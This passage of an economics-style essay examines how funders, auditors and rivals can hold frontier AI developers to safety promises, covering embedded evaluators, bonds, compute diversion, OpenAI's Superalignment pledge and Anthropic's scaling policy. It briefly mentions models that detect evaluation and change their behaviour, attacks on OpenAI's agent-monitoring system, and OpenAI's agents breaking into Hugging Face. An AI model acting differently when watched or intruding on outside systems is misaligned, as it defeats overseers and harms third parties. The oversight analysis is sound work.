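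| What the company can keep out of print | A few narrow categories | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |
| Penalty for a bad finding | None announced | None announced |

OpenAI has agreed not to withhold evidence simply because it is unfavourable. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that Apollo can suggest employees to interview. But the company can refuse access for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, and an outsider will often be unable to tell whether the reason given is valid or an excuse.

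The blogger thezvi gives more of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This right is useful because a company has some reason to confirm a harmless fact, so readers can learn something from a refusal. They learn less if OpenAI often refuses for ordinary reasons of confidentiality.

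METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. METR can choose what to look for within that run. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's safety tests, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the ones outsiders have the least chance of learning about in any other way.

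thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. The assessors can't read the company's internal messages on Slack, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired agree that the company has retreated from the promise. They also think the arrangement makes it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants to hide. thezvi says that OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing them involved sharing information during an outside safety collaboration, and that the dismissals may discourage other employees from talking to assessors, whether or not they were justified.

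The critics seem right about the difference in access, and an agreed scope has some of the weakness of an inspection announced in advance, because a company that knows which models and months Apollo will examine also knows which ones it won't. Evaluators with narrow access can still find real faults in the part of the company they cover. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and had found a number of new vulnerabilities.

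Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. Even unlimited access would not remove this difficulty.

### Who pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on the company may prefer not to find anything. Suppose auditors suppress half of the lies they discover because they fear losing a client. With a penalty of $8 billion, the funder would have to audit 40% of claims instead of 20%. With a penalty of $0.5 billion, even auditing every claim wouldn't deter a $2 billion lie.

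Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting firm, as an embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture wouldn't meet.

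Goodfire, OpenAI's fourth assessor, studies what happens inside models and will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion earlier in 2026. Goodfire stayed independent because its managers thought it would be worth more if it sold its technology to several developers. Anthropic also invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025. Goodfire may be very good at finding faults that OpenAI wants to fix, but a regulator should hesitate to treat a possible acquisition target as an independent auditor.

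METR is in a better position because, according to its *Featured Research*, it accepts no compensation for its evaluations, though AI companies have given it free access to their models. It still depends on companies for that access, and a company that disliked its findings could decline to renew the arrangement.

A principal who has money at stake can reduce this dependence by choosing and paying the auditor herself. She could also make the company repay an instalment if the auditor finds that it lied, which would supply the missing penalty. But she should settle the auditor's access before adding the penalty, because a company that voluntarily gives evaluators access may allow much less of it once their findings can cost it $2 billion.

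### Rivals as auditors

A rival has the expertise to audit an AI company and no wish to please it. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for safety problems in the summer of 2025 and published the results. The companies later negotiated a more formal arrangement.

Lawyers for OpenAI and Anthropic worked early in 2026 on a legally binding agreement to look for weaknesses and hidden risks in each other's models, according to SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*. SBS was relaying The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, which first reported the talks on 21 September 2026. Both companies declined to comment. A person familiar with the talks said it was unclear whether the companies had completed the agreement before OpenAI's agents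 broke into Hugging Face.

Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, says that the companies abandoned the deal, but his source is a podcast that summarised other reporting and didn't say why they abandoned it. Better-sourced accounts establish only that the companies came close to an agreement.

The agreement would have allowed only limited checks in any case. According to AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic*, it covered commercially available models but not unreleased ones, and neither company would have kept the other's data. A tester could have caught a rival exaggerating the safety of a released model, but not hiding a dangerous unreleased one.

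Rivals also have reasons to mislead. Each gains if customers believe the other's models are unsafe, so it may raise too many alarms. Or both may quietly agree to be lenient, since each can embarrass the other. Competition law is another obstacle. SBS reports that Amodei had worried cooperation between leading companies might break antitrust law. On 20 September, paying subscribers filed a class action over his proposal that the industry coordinate the pace of AI development.

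Ehsan explains why such a deal is hard to sustain more persuasively than he shows that this one failed. A company that tests a rival's model learns that model's weaknesses and could use its answers to train a cheaper imitation. A written warning from a rival would also be valuable evidence for anyone who later sued the company that received it. Elon Musk, who has proposed that AI companies review each other's models before release, said that a company's liability would be "enormous" if it ignored such a warning. The risk of liability would make a company take a warning seriously, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to advise against signing the agreement. Ehsan concludes that cross-testing would have to be compulsory, because a company that stays out of a voluntary scheme avoids creating evidence against itself.

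## Limited liability and the diversion of funds at frontier developers

A penalty of $8 billion deters a company from lying only if the company can pay it. Green and Taylor's deadlines, rents and random cancellation all depend on the assumptions that the company has no money of its own and is tempted to divert the funder's. The largest AI developers, however, are rich and more likely to divert computing power and researchers' time than cash.

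### Three kinds of limited liability

In the models, limited liability is a floor on payments, so the funder can never make the company pay her.

In company law, limited liability protects shareholders. If a company owes more than it owns, its creditors can take everything the company has, but not its shareholders' houses or other investments.

Economists who study accidents call a company judgment-proof when it couldn't pay in full for the harm it might cause. Such a company has less at stake than its potential victims do.

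Suppose a developer has $100 billion in cash and little else. It could easily promise to pay the detector's funder $5 billion if it fails, so it doesn't need a payment floor. If it owed $300 billion, its shareholders would lose only their shares. It could pay for an accident that did $10 billion of damage, but it would be judgment-proof against one that did $1 trillion.

A rich company can also negotiate a payment floor that it doesn't need. For instance, Amazon and OpenAI agreed to limit the damages either could claim under their investment contract.

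### What a bond would buy

As in the example of weak and strong tools, a company with enough money could buy the project. In the two-step project, each step costs $1 billion and takes a year on average, and the tool is worth $6 billion. The company would pay the funder $4 billion at the start, cover the running costs itself and collect $6 billion when it delivers the tool.

The company would then be spending its own money, so it would have no reason to divert it, and the funder wouldn't need reports, a deadline or a threat of cancellation. But to be 99% sure of finishing, the company would need enough money for 6.6 years of work, which comes to about $10.6 billion including the price.

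A smaller sum would also help. Suppose the funder still pays the running costs and offers the soft-deadline contract, but the company must put up a bond, which it gets back only through the reward for a finished tool. When φ, the yearly gain from diversion, is $0.5 billion, the contract is worth $1.68 billion to the company, so it would be willing to put up that much. In return for a larger bond, the funder can offer a later soft deadline, which makes the contract worth more to the company. Green and Taylor's formulas give these results, in billions of dollars.

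| Bond | Soft deadline | Expected value of the project | Funder's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.90 years | 3.33 | 1.64 |
| 1.68 | 1.90 years | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 2.50 | 3.53 years | 3.81 | 3.81 |
| 5.00 | 8.53 years | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The first $1.68 billion of the bond only moves money from the company to the funder. Any amount beyond that makes the project more likely to succeed, and a $5 billion bond recovers almost everything the funder loses by not being able to watch the company.

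A company that could afford the bond might still refuse to post it, because it has other uses for the money. Suppose the money would earn 16 percentage points a year more in the company's own business than it would while posted as a bond. Tying up $2.5 billion for about two years would then cost the company roughly $800 million, while the bond adds only about $490 million to the value of the project. If the difference in returns were 5 points, the cost would be $250 million and the bond would be worthwhile. The company would also have to trust the funder, who could profit from cancelling a good project once the bond was posted.

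### What a developer could pledge

Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, when it filed a prospectus to list its shares. It had a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). The loss is weak evidence that Anthropic had nothing to pledge, because most of it came from a rise in the company's valuation. Anthropic had raised money through notes that convert into shares, and these became a larger liability in its accounts when the valuation rose. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* puts its operating loss, which excludes such changes, at $693 million.

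Cash is the simplest asset to pledge. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. It could post a $5 billion bond many times over, so for a project the size of our detector, a payment floor would be the parties' choice rather than a limit set by the company's finances.

Anthropic has also made spending commitments that both Mowshowitz and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put at roughly $800 billion, about six times its cash. Mowshowitz identifies them as commitments to buy computing power. If the company got into trouble, a funder with only a promise of payment would have to compete with its suppliers to be paid. The funder would be safer if a third party held the money in a separate account from the start.

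Anthropic could instead pledge part of its revenue. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, so at that pace 5% would be about $1.6 billion a year. But customers may leave after the kind of failure that triggers a penalty. Financial Express reports that five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of the year. If all five left, the pledged amount would fall by about a quarter.

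Equity is the largest but least dependable asset. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026), some current and prospective investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion in late October, down from roughly $2 trillion a week earlier. The fall followed the release of some financial details at an investor event. A pledge of 1% of the shares would have lost about $5 billion in value that week.

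More seriously, equity loses value in the same events that trigger a penalty. Suppose a developer promises to pay $10 billion if an auditor finds that it lied about a model's safety, and that such a finding would cut its share price by 60%. The developer would have to pledge shares worth $25 billion at the start for them to be worth $10 billion after the finding. If the finding would make the shares worthless, no number of them would be enough.

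An investor who owns part of the developer bears part of any penalty the developer pays it. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, so it would in effect pay about $2.7 billion of a $10 billion penalty that OpenAI owed it.

A cloud partner could also reduce the supply of chips to a developer that depends on them if it caught the developer lying. This would hurt the developer immediately, however little cash it had, but the partner would lose the sales.

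### A trillion-dollar harm

These sums are large enough for most contracts. They are small compared with the harm that some people fear from advanced AI.

Suppose a developer's next model has a 2% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and precautions would reduce that chance to 1%. The precautions would prevent $10 billion of harm on average. But if the firm can lose only $200 billion, they reduce its own expected loss by just $2 billion. If they cost $5 billion, society would benefit from them, but the firm won't pay for them. It would pay only if it could lose about $500 billion or more.

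Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes an effect in the opposite direction, which T. Randolph Beard identified in 1990. If the disaster happens, victims will take whatever the firm has left, so the money it spent on precautions comes out of their compensation. With a 1% chance of disaster, a dollar of precautions therefore has an expected cost to the firm of 99 cents. With a 40% chance, the expected cost would be only 60 cents, and a firm with few assets might even be too careful. The effect is very small for the unlikely disasters at issue here.

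The $200 billion figure matters much more, because a firm's cash and buildings may be worth that much, but its shareholders also own its future profits. If investors value a developer at $1.5 trillion and a disaster would make its shares worthless, a one-percentage-point reduction in the chance of disaster is worth $15 billion to them, which is more than the $10 billion of harm to outsiders. The owners would therefore have a strong reason to prevent a disaster, even though the firm still couldn't compensate its victims in full after losing that value.

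Shareholders would value the precautions less if they thought the company might survive, either because investigators failed to trace the harm to its model or because a government rescued it. If the company had an even chance of surviving, and shareholders lost nothing if it did, the precautions would be worth $7.5 billion to them. Competition could matter even more. If the precautions delayed a model long enough to cost the company 2% of its value, shareholders would lose $30 billion and would rather take the risk.

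### Would insurance help?

A law could require developers to insure against the harm they might cause. Without that requirement, a judgment-proof company would gain nothing by insuring against damages it would never pay. An insurer that can see how careful a developer is will charge less for a safer one, so the developer pays for some of the risk before anything goes wrong. Trout cites studies of environmental damage which find that firms with too few assets take less care and that compulsory insurance can help.

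A law could make developers hold a minimum amount of assets instead of insurance. Trout reports that theorists disagree about which is better. Asset requirements may suit risks where the firm mainly controls the chance of an accident, and insurance may suit risks where the firm mainly controls the size of the damage.

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks but didn't fund his research, asks whether the leading developers could pay an unexpected bill of $20 billion. He chose that amount because it seems to be about the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. He thinks it extremely unlikely that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon would be unable to pay. He finds it plausible that many start-ups couldn't, because most of what they own is software, know-how and the loyalty of staff who can leave. He is unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might be able to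 raise the money if their investors weren't frightened. He thinks xAI is more likely to be able to pay, because Elon Musk backs it and it controls a large supercomputer.

These judgments go out of date quickly. Trout used a valuation of about $60 billion for Anthropic, but in October 2026 investors valued it at about 25 times that. Anthropic's cash alone would now cover the $20 billion more than six times over.

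Trout concludes, contrary to his earlier work, that developers' inability to pay isn't the problem where insurance could do the most good. He thinks other distortions matter at least as much: the race for market share, safety research that rivals can copy, the harm one company's accident would do to the whole industry's reputation, and overconfident founders. He argues that Sam Altman and Elon Musk probably wouldn't behave very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident.

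He may well be right about the race, but this thought experiment doesn't show it. In the example above, putting another $20 billion at stake makes the precautions worth only $200 million more to the firm, and another $80 billion makes them worth $800 million more. When the precautions cost billions, a firm whose only problem was that it couldn't pay for the harm would also change its behavior very little. The $20 billion test is similarly limited because it is based on what insurers can afford, not on what a disaster might cost. A developer can pass it easily and still be judgment-proof against a harm fifty times as large.

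Insurance can also make a company less careful, because someone else will pay for the damage. Trout argues that insurers reduce harm overall only if their efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. Insurers can inspect the company, refuse to cover it, make it bear part of each loss, or pay for safety research. He proposes a narrow requirement to insure against catastrophes, which ordinary policies mostly exclude. He would prefer this cover to come from one specialised insurer that the leading developers own jointly.

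That insurer would face the same problem as our funder. If it charges less for models that seem safe, a developer gains by overstating its models' safety. Joint ownership would give each developer a reason to check the others' claims, since each would help pay for the others' disasters. Joint ownership would also require developers to open their records to the insurer, and they would worry about what their rivals might learn.

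### Where the diverted money goes

In Green and Taylor's model, diverted money brings the principal nothing. At an AI developer, diversion would more often mean moving chips and researchers from safety to capabilities. This can happen without fraud, for instance when a safety researcher spends three months helping with a product launch. The effect on the principal depends on who she is. A public funder loses the research she paid for, as in the model. A regulator is worse off than in the model, because she gets less safety work and a more capable AI system to worry about. An investor or cloud partner may gain from the diversion.

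Suppose a developer can use $1 billion of chips and salaries for either safety or capability work. Safety work would raise the developer's value by $1.1 billion, by making its products more dependable, and would prevent $3 billion of expected harm to outsiders. Capability work would raise its value by $1.2 billion and prevent no harm. The developer moves the resources to capabilities, and an investor who owns a quarter of it gains $25 million. She has no reason to look for the diversion and some reason to encourage it, even if her contract forbids it.

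Both uses in this example are worth more to the developer than they cost. Green and Taylor rule that out by assuming that φ is never more than c, the cost of the work, so letting an agent divert money is never a cheaper way to reward him than paying him. It could be cheaper if chips are scarce. A developer might value $1 billion worth of chips at $1.5 billion because it can't buy more at any price. A cloud partner who owed the developer a reward of $1.5 billion could then save $500 million by letting it use those chips however it liked. This contract would make sense for a partner who wanted better models, but a funder who wanted safer ones would be rewarding safety research with chips that the developer could use to make models more capable.

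Even an investor who cares about safety may find it hard to detect that funds have been diverted, because the chips are still running, the staff are still at their desks, and the company may be doing better than ever. As in Holmström and Milgrom's multitask model, effort shifts towards the work that brings a visible reward.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made the best-documented promise by a developer to devote computing power to safety. Its *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this work. The team aimed to solve the main technical problems within those four years.

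OpenAI closed the team less than a year later. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, spoke to about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said that it never received close to 20%. Its computing power came from OpenAI's ordinary budget, which managers reviewed every quarter. When the team asked for more between reviews, they routinely refused. After both leaders resigned in May 2024, OpenAI told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was moving them to other work. In public posts, Leike said that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

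The New Yorker later reported, according to Tech Brew, that the team got only about 1% to 2% of the company's computing power, on its oldest hardware.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and people from a disappointed team may remember its treatment as worse than it was. They also disagreed about timing. Most said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and lost his influence, but one said it had existed from the start. Still, they agreed about the size of the shortfall, and OpenAI didn't answer Kahn's request for comment. There is good evidence that the team received far less than 20%, but much weaker evidence for an exact figure, partly because nobody had said how to calculate it.

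OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether this meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the 20% in the last year. Under the last reading, OpenAI could not have broken its promise before 2026.

The team's share also depends on the total it is measured against. OpenAI promised a share of the computing power it had already secured, so the promised amount would shrink as a share of a growing total. Suppose the company used 100 units in the first year and doubled its use each year. A team that received 5 units every year would have 5% of the total in the first year and about 0.6% in the fourth, exactly as promised. A report that the team had 1% or 2% therefore doesn't show by itself that OpenAI broke its word. Kahn's reporting is stronger evidence, because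 his sources compared the team's share with what OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

The announcement also left open whether "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. The 20% was for the problem, and OpenAI said it expected many teams to help solve it, so it could also have counted those teams' computing power toward the 20%.

Even a precise promise would have been hard to enforce. OpenAI made its promise to the public, which had paid nothing for it and had no contract. The people with the best claim to be principals were the researchers who joined because of the promise, since the announcement that contained it also invited them to apply. They were in a poor position to complain, because Kahn reports that departing employees had to sign agreements that let OpenAI take back their shares if they criticised it. Altman said he hadn't known about that term and that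 OpenAI had never enforced it.

We can't tell from this whether OpenAI meant what it promised in 2023. A company can make such a promise sincerely, and chips can then become scarcer. Each hour of computing that it gives to safety could then earn more if used for products, so the company is more tempted to divert it even if nobody's intentions have changed.

In August 2026, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported the same percentage for the extra computing power used to watch models for dangerous behaviour. If a training run needs 100 units of computing power, monitoring that adds 20% brings the total to 120, so monitoring takes a sixth of the total. This is a real use of resources, but monitoring today's models is different from research into controlling future ones. A contract that promised a fifth of computing power to "safety" would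 have to specify which of the two counted.

### Meters, separate budgets and audits

Computing power is easier to measure than research progress. Data centres already record which jobs run on which chips and for how long. A funder could ask the cloud provider for a monthly total of the hours a named team used, adjusted for chip speed. The adjustment matters because a team with 2% of a company's chips has less than 0.7% of its computing power if those chips are a third as fast as the company's average. Such monthly totals would have prevented much of the disagreement between OpenAI and its researchers.

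A meter doesn't record what the work was for. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful, so a company could reasonably call that training either safety or capability research. The funder could reduce the problem by paying only for jobs that a named team starts, but the company would choose who is on the team.

A ring-fenced budget gives the team computing power that managers can't reassign. For example, the funder might buy the computing hours herself and let only the team use them. The Superalignment team instead had a four-year promise of computing power that depended on quarterly decisions and on a leader with enough influence to win them.

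In the soft-deadline model, ring-fencing reduces φ. If it halves the company's gain from diversion, from $0.5 billion a year to $0.25 billion, the funder can guarantee the money for 2.9 years instead of 1.9, and her expected gain rises from $1.64 billion to $2.60 billion. She should be willing to pay up to about $950 million for the ring-fencing.

But the company can respond by cutting its own spending. Suppose it had planned to spend $100 million on alignment research, and the funder adds a ring-fenced $60 million. If the company then cuts its own contribution to $40 million, the total is still $100 million and the company has $60 million more for capabilities, even though every hour on the funder's meter went to safety research. To prevent this, she would have to make her money conditional on the company not cutting its own spending, which would require seeing its whole safety budget. The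 United States attaches a similar condition, called maintenance of effort, to some federal grants.

A spending audit could check that budget by comparing the promised amounts with payroll, chip records and the dates on which staff changed teams. This should be easier than judging whether a model is dangerous, because an auditor can find that a team got 2% instead of the promised 20% without evaluating its research. The audit condition for penalties also applies here. If moving resources gains the company $200 million and an audit has a one-in-four chance of discovering it, the company must lose that gain and pay at least another $600 million if caught.

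OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors are not about spending. The list of resources that thezvi quotes doesn't mention budgets or staff time. The agreements could still be a starting point for a spending audit, since OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out procedures for conflicts of interest, disputes and publication that an auditor would also need.

| Remedy | What it would have changed at OpenAI | How a company could get around it |
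|---|---|---|
| Metered computing power | Everyone could have agreed on how much the team used | By labelling capability work as safety work |
| Ring-fenced budget | The team wouldn't have had to ask managers for its share | By cutting its own safety spending |
| Spending audit | An outsider could have compared the promise with the records | By moving people and chips in ways the records don't show |

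The three work better together. A cloud partner could provide the meter cheaply, but it shouldn't also choose the auditor, since it may gain from more capable models.

### When limited liability has no bite

If these controls worked perfectly, the company could no longer profit from diverting the funder's chips. It could still neglect the project, because the work takes the attention of its best researchers. Green and Taylor observe in a footnote that limited liability "has no bite" if the agent bears a cost when he works, instead of gaining when he diverts money, and if nothing succeeds without effort. The funder then does as well as she would if she could watch the agent.

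To see why, suppose the funder pays for the chips directly, and the same $0.5 billion a year is now the company's cost of effort. She promises $1 billion for the finished tool, whenever it arrives. A company that hasn't found the pattern expects to need two more years, which would cost it $1 billion, so it just breaks even. A company that has found the pattern expects to spend only another $0.5 billion, so it continues. The funder needs no deadline or reports, and she leaves the company no rent. Being able to fine the company wouldn't help her either, because an idle company already gets nothing.

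If the company can now gain $0.5 billion a year by diverting her money and faces no deadline, it could keep doing so forever, and a $1 billion reward wouldn't persuade it to finish. She needs either a deadline or a company that can put its own money at risk. A payment floor therefore costs her money when the company can profit without working, and diversion is a problem only when she can't make the company pay for the opportunity.

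| | The company can divert her money | The company only bears a cost of effort |
|---|---|---|
| It can't pay her anything | She needs deadlines, reports and rents | She pays the expected cost of effort on delivery |
| It can post a large bond | It can buy the project | She pays the expected cost of effort on delivery |

The right-hand column applies only if an idle company makes no progress. The opening example of weak and strong tools shows why this matters. The company earned a rent of 1/2 in that example, although it had nothing to divert, because a moderate effort also had a fair chance of producing a strong tool. If the company could only idle or make a full effort, the funder could pay it 2.4 for a strong tool, exactly covering its costs, and keep the full 4.

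An AI developer is quite likely to make progress without much effort, because its next general model may do some of the safety research by itself. Suppose a project needs one breakthrough, which a company achieves at a rate of once a year if it works and at a fifth of that rate if it is idle. Effort then adds only 0.8 to the rate, so success must leave the company $625 million better off than continuing. An idle company has a one-in-five chance each year of collecting that bonus, and that chance is worth $125 million. Each year the funder adds to the contract now costs her $125 million in rent, so she needs a deadline again. Diversion in the same project would cost her $500 million a year.

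Everybody must also know that the project can succeed. Li's company has nothing to divert and makes no progress when it idles, but it still earns a rent, because idling preserves its optimism about the project. A funder of research into detecting deception may well face the same uncertainty about success. Meters and audits would then lower the rent she pays, but she would still need to decide when to stop.

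## Outside money, commitment and what the developer itself knows

A funder's threat to stop paying works only if losing the money would hurt the company. In Green and Taylor's model it always would, because the principal has unlimited money and the agent has none, so the project ends when she stops paying. Green and Taylor also assume that the agent gains nothing from success except his pay, has no better offer, always knows how much progress he has made, and faces a principal who can carry out any threat. AI developers depart from each of these assumptions, and each departure changes the contract.

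### When somebody else will pay

A small safety group fits the model well. Suppose four researchers depend entirely on one grant of $1 million a year. If the funder stops paying, they lose their salaries, so her threat to stop affects everything the group does.

Anthropic is a very different agent. It has $131 billion in cash, and in the first half of 2026 it took in $1 billion about every eleven days. A funder who pays it $1 billion a year for the deception detector can end that project, but she has little influence over anything else the company does.

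The company's own cash doesn't weaken the funder's threat to end the detector project, because in the model the company fears losing money that it could divert, and it gains nothing by diverting its own. Her threat does weaken if another outsider will pay instead. Suppose that in the earlier project, with one visible breakthrough and a $6 billion tool, a second funder would pay for one more year after the deadline and keep the tool. A company that succeeds early gives up that extra year, which is worth $0.5 billion to it. The first funder therefore has to add $0.5 billion to the reward at every date, and her expected gain falls from $3.35 billion to $2.90 billion.

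Funders could restore the threat by agreeing to stop funding together. Anthropic has promised to spend about six times its cash, so it depends on customers and investors as a group, if not on any one of them. But each investor would be tempted to invest on good terms when the others left. A regulator is in a stronger position, because a developer can replace an investor more easily than it can replace permission to operate in a large country.

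### Equity, mission and better offers

If a finished detector is worth $0.5 billion to the company itself, perhaps because customers will trust its models more, the funder can cut the reward by that amount. If the detector would instead embarrass the company by exposing deception in its products, the funder has to pay more.

| One-breakthrough project | Best deadline | Reward, from first day to last | Funder's expected gain |
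|---|---|---|---|
| Company cares only about pay | 2.30 years | $1.65 billion to $0.5 billion | $3.35 billion |
| Tool gains the company $0.5 billion | 2.40 years | $1.20 billion to nothing | $3.80 billion |
| Tool costs the company $0.5 billion | 2.20 years | $2.10 billion to $1 billion | $2.90 billion |

Equity can give staff a reason to support a safety tool or to oppose it, because the tool may raise or lower the developer's value. A funder should therefore ask how the tool would affect the developer's business before assuming that its owners want the tool.

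A sense of mission encourages honesty as well as effort. In the soft-deadline contract, a company without the pattern is indifferent between admitting this and lying. If it also cares a little about finishing the tool, it strictly prefers to tell the truth, because its chance of finishing is then 46%, compared with 43% if it lies and then works. The chance is higher because the clock doesn't run during probation.

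This works only if the company and the principal want the same thing. A developer that believes it is more careful than its rivals may sincerely think the world is safer if it stays ahead. It then has a moral reason, as well as a commercial one, to play down a capability that would lead a regulator to stop it.

If a rival funder offers the company terms worth $2.5 billion, more than the $1.68 billion it expects from the soft-deadline contract, our funder has to match them. Her cheapest way to do so is to move the soft deadline from 1.90 to 3.53 years. Her gain falls from $1.64 billion to $1.31 billion, but the project is more likely to succeed, and the total gain rises.

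An offer that arrives halfway through does more damage. Under the original contract, reporting the pattern is worth $1.23 billion to the company. If a rival would pay $2 billion for it, the company will show it to the rival and not tell the funder. The funder can prevent this by owning the pattern from the start or by raising the reward for the finished tool. Offering more time instead would again tempt companies that had found nothing.

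### Would a funder really stop?

Random cancellation requires a funder to abandon a project she still wants. The money she has already spent should not affect her decision, but it may make stopping harder to explain to her board.

Sponsors do sometimes stop a project late. Feng and colleagues cite the V.C. Summer nuclear project in South Carolina, which ended in 2017 after a series of setbacks and left the public with a $9 billion bill. Because of those setbacks, the case doesn't show that a sponsor would cancel a project that still looked worth finishing. They also list the Sydney Opera House, whose sponsors continued although it ran ten years late and 1,400% over budget. A funder can also waive her own terms when she wants the investment, as Amazon reportedly did when it paid its last $35 billion for OpenAI before OpenAI had met either condition.

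A funder who expects to run more projects has a reason to keep her word. In the soft-deadline example, giving in saves a project worth at most $0.96 billion to her. But if the next company hears that she gave in, her threat won't deter it from diverting her money, and she loses the $1.64 billion she could have expected from that project. So keeping her word is worthwhile if the chance of another such project is above about 59%.

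However, if the cancellation date was secret, the next company can't learn that the funder gave in. She could ignore the date and let everyone believe it hadn't come. To build a reputation, she would have to leave a sealed record of the date with someone independent, who would publish it when the project ended. A funder who can't arrange this does better to allow more time at the start, as Feng and colleagues found.

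### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Developers also threaten to stop their own work. In September 2023, Anthropic published a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which set levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the policy's central promise was to pause development and deployment if Anthropic couldn't put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise.

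Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that governments had been slow to act and that a single company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards.

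Such a pledge is fragile, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose pausing alone would cost a developer $100 billion, and breaking its word would cost it $20 billion in lost trust. The developer would then break its word. If its rivals paused too, pausing might cost it only $10 billion, and it would keep its promise. A pledge that depends on what rivals do can therefore be believable when an unconditional one is not.

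Version 3.0 contains pledges of this kind. They apply to models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case, it will delay until its safeguards match theirs. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds. It doesn't have to delay if it is unsure, so its rivals' secrecy weakens the pledges.

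Williams and Freund point out that the old promise also discouraged Anthropic from being honest, because declaring a higher capability level would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. Curello and Sinander's model predicts trouble here, because disclosure would have left the company worse off than silence. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company's risk assessment seemed to be under "distortive pressure".

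Without the pledge, Anthropic loses less by admitting danger, but the admission also does less to protect anyone. The company now has to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and has promised to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant risks in absolute terms. It can still release the model if it judges that the benefits justify the risks. Williams and Freund think a real pause would have been a more credible warning, and economists would agree, since a company that gives up billions of dollars shows that it believes what it says. Still, Williams and Freund came to view the new policy more favourably, because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and preferred an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep.

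Critics and defenders disagree about whether Anthropic had made a promise. Karnofsky says that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had an exception for cases where rivals went ahead without similar safeguards. But he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the critic Oliver Habryka recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He argues that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says that people relied on the old promises and that only statements of intent remain, though he credits Anthropic with admitting this before it had to break them. Another commenter on LessWrong objects that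 few people had mentioned how much Anthropic's leaders stood to gain financially from its success.

Habryka is right about commitment in the economist's sense, but even a revocable promise can change what a company does. Karnofsky believes Anthropic's defences against misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons are stronger than they would have been without something like the policy. The promise gave many busy teams a shared target, and missing it would have been embarrassing.

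The new policy is just as easy to change. Anthropic's board can amend it after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and doesn't have to publish the new version until the day it takes effect. Anthropic lists three further versions from April and May 2026. An investor who wanted a promise to last could require six months' notice of any weakening, or a deposit that the developer would lose. In the example above, the deposit would have to exceed $80 billion to make the developer pause alone, which is more than most investors could ask for. A smaller promise would be easier to secure. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have committed to minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, and an auditor could check either.

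### When the developer doesn't know

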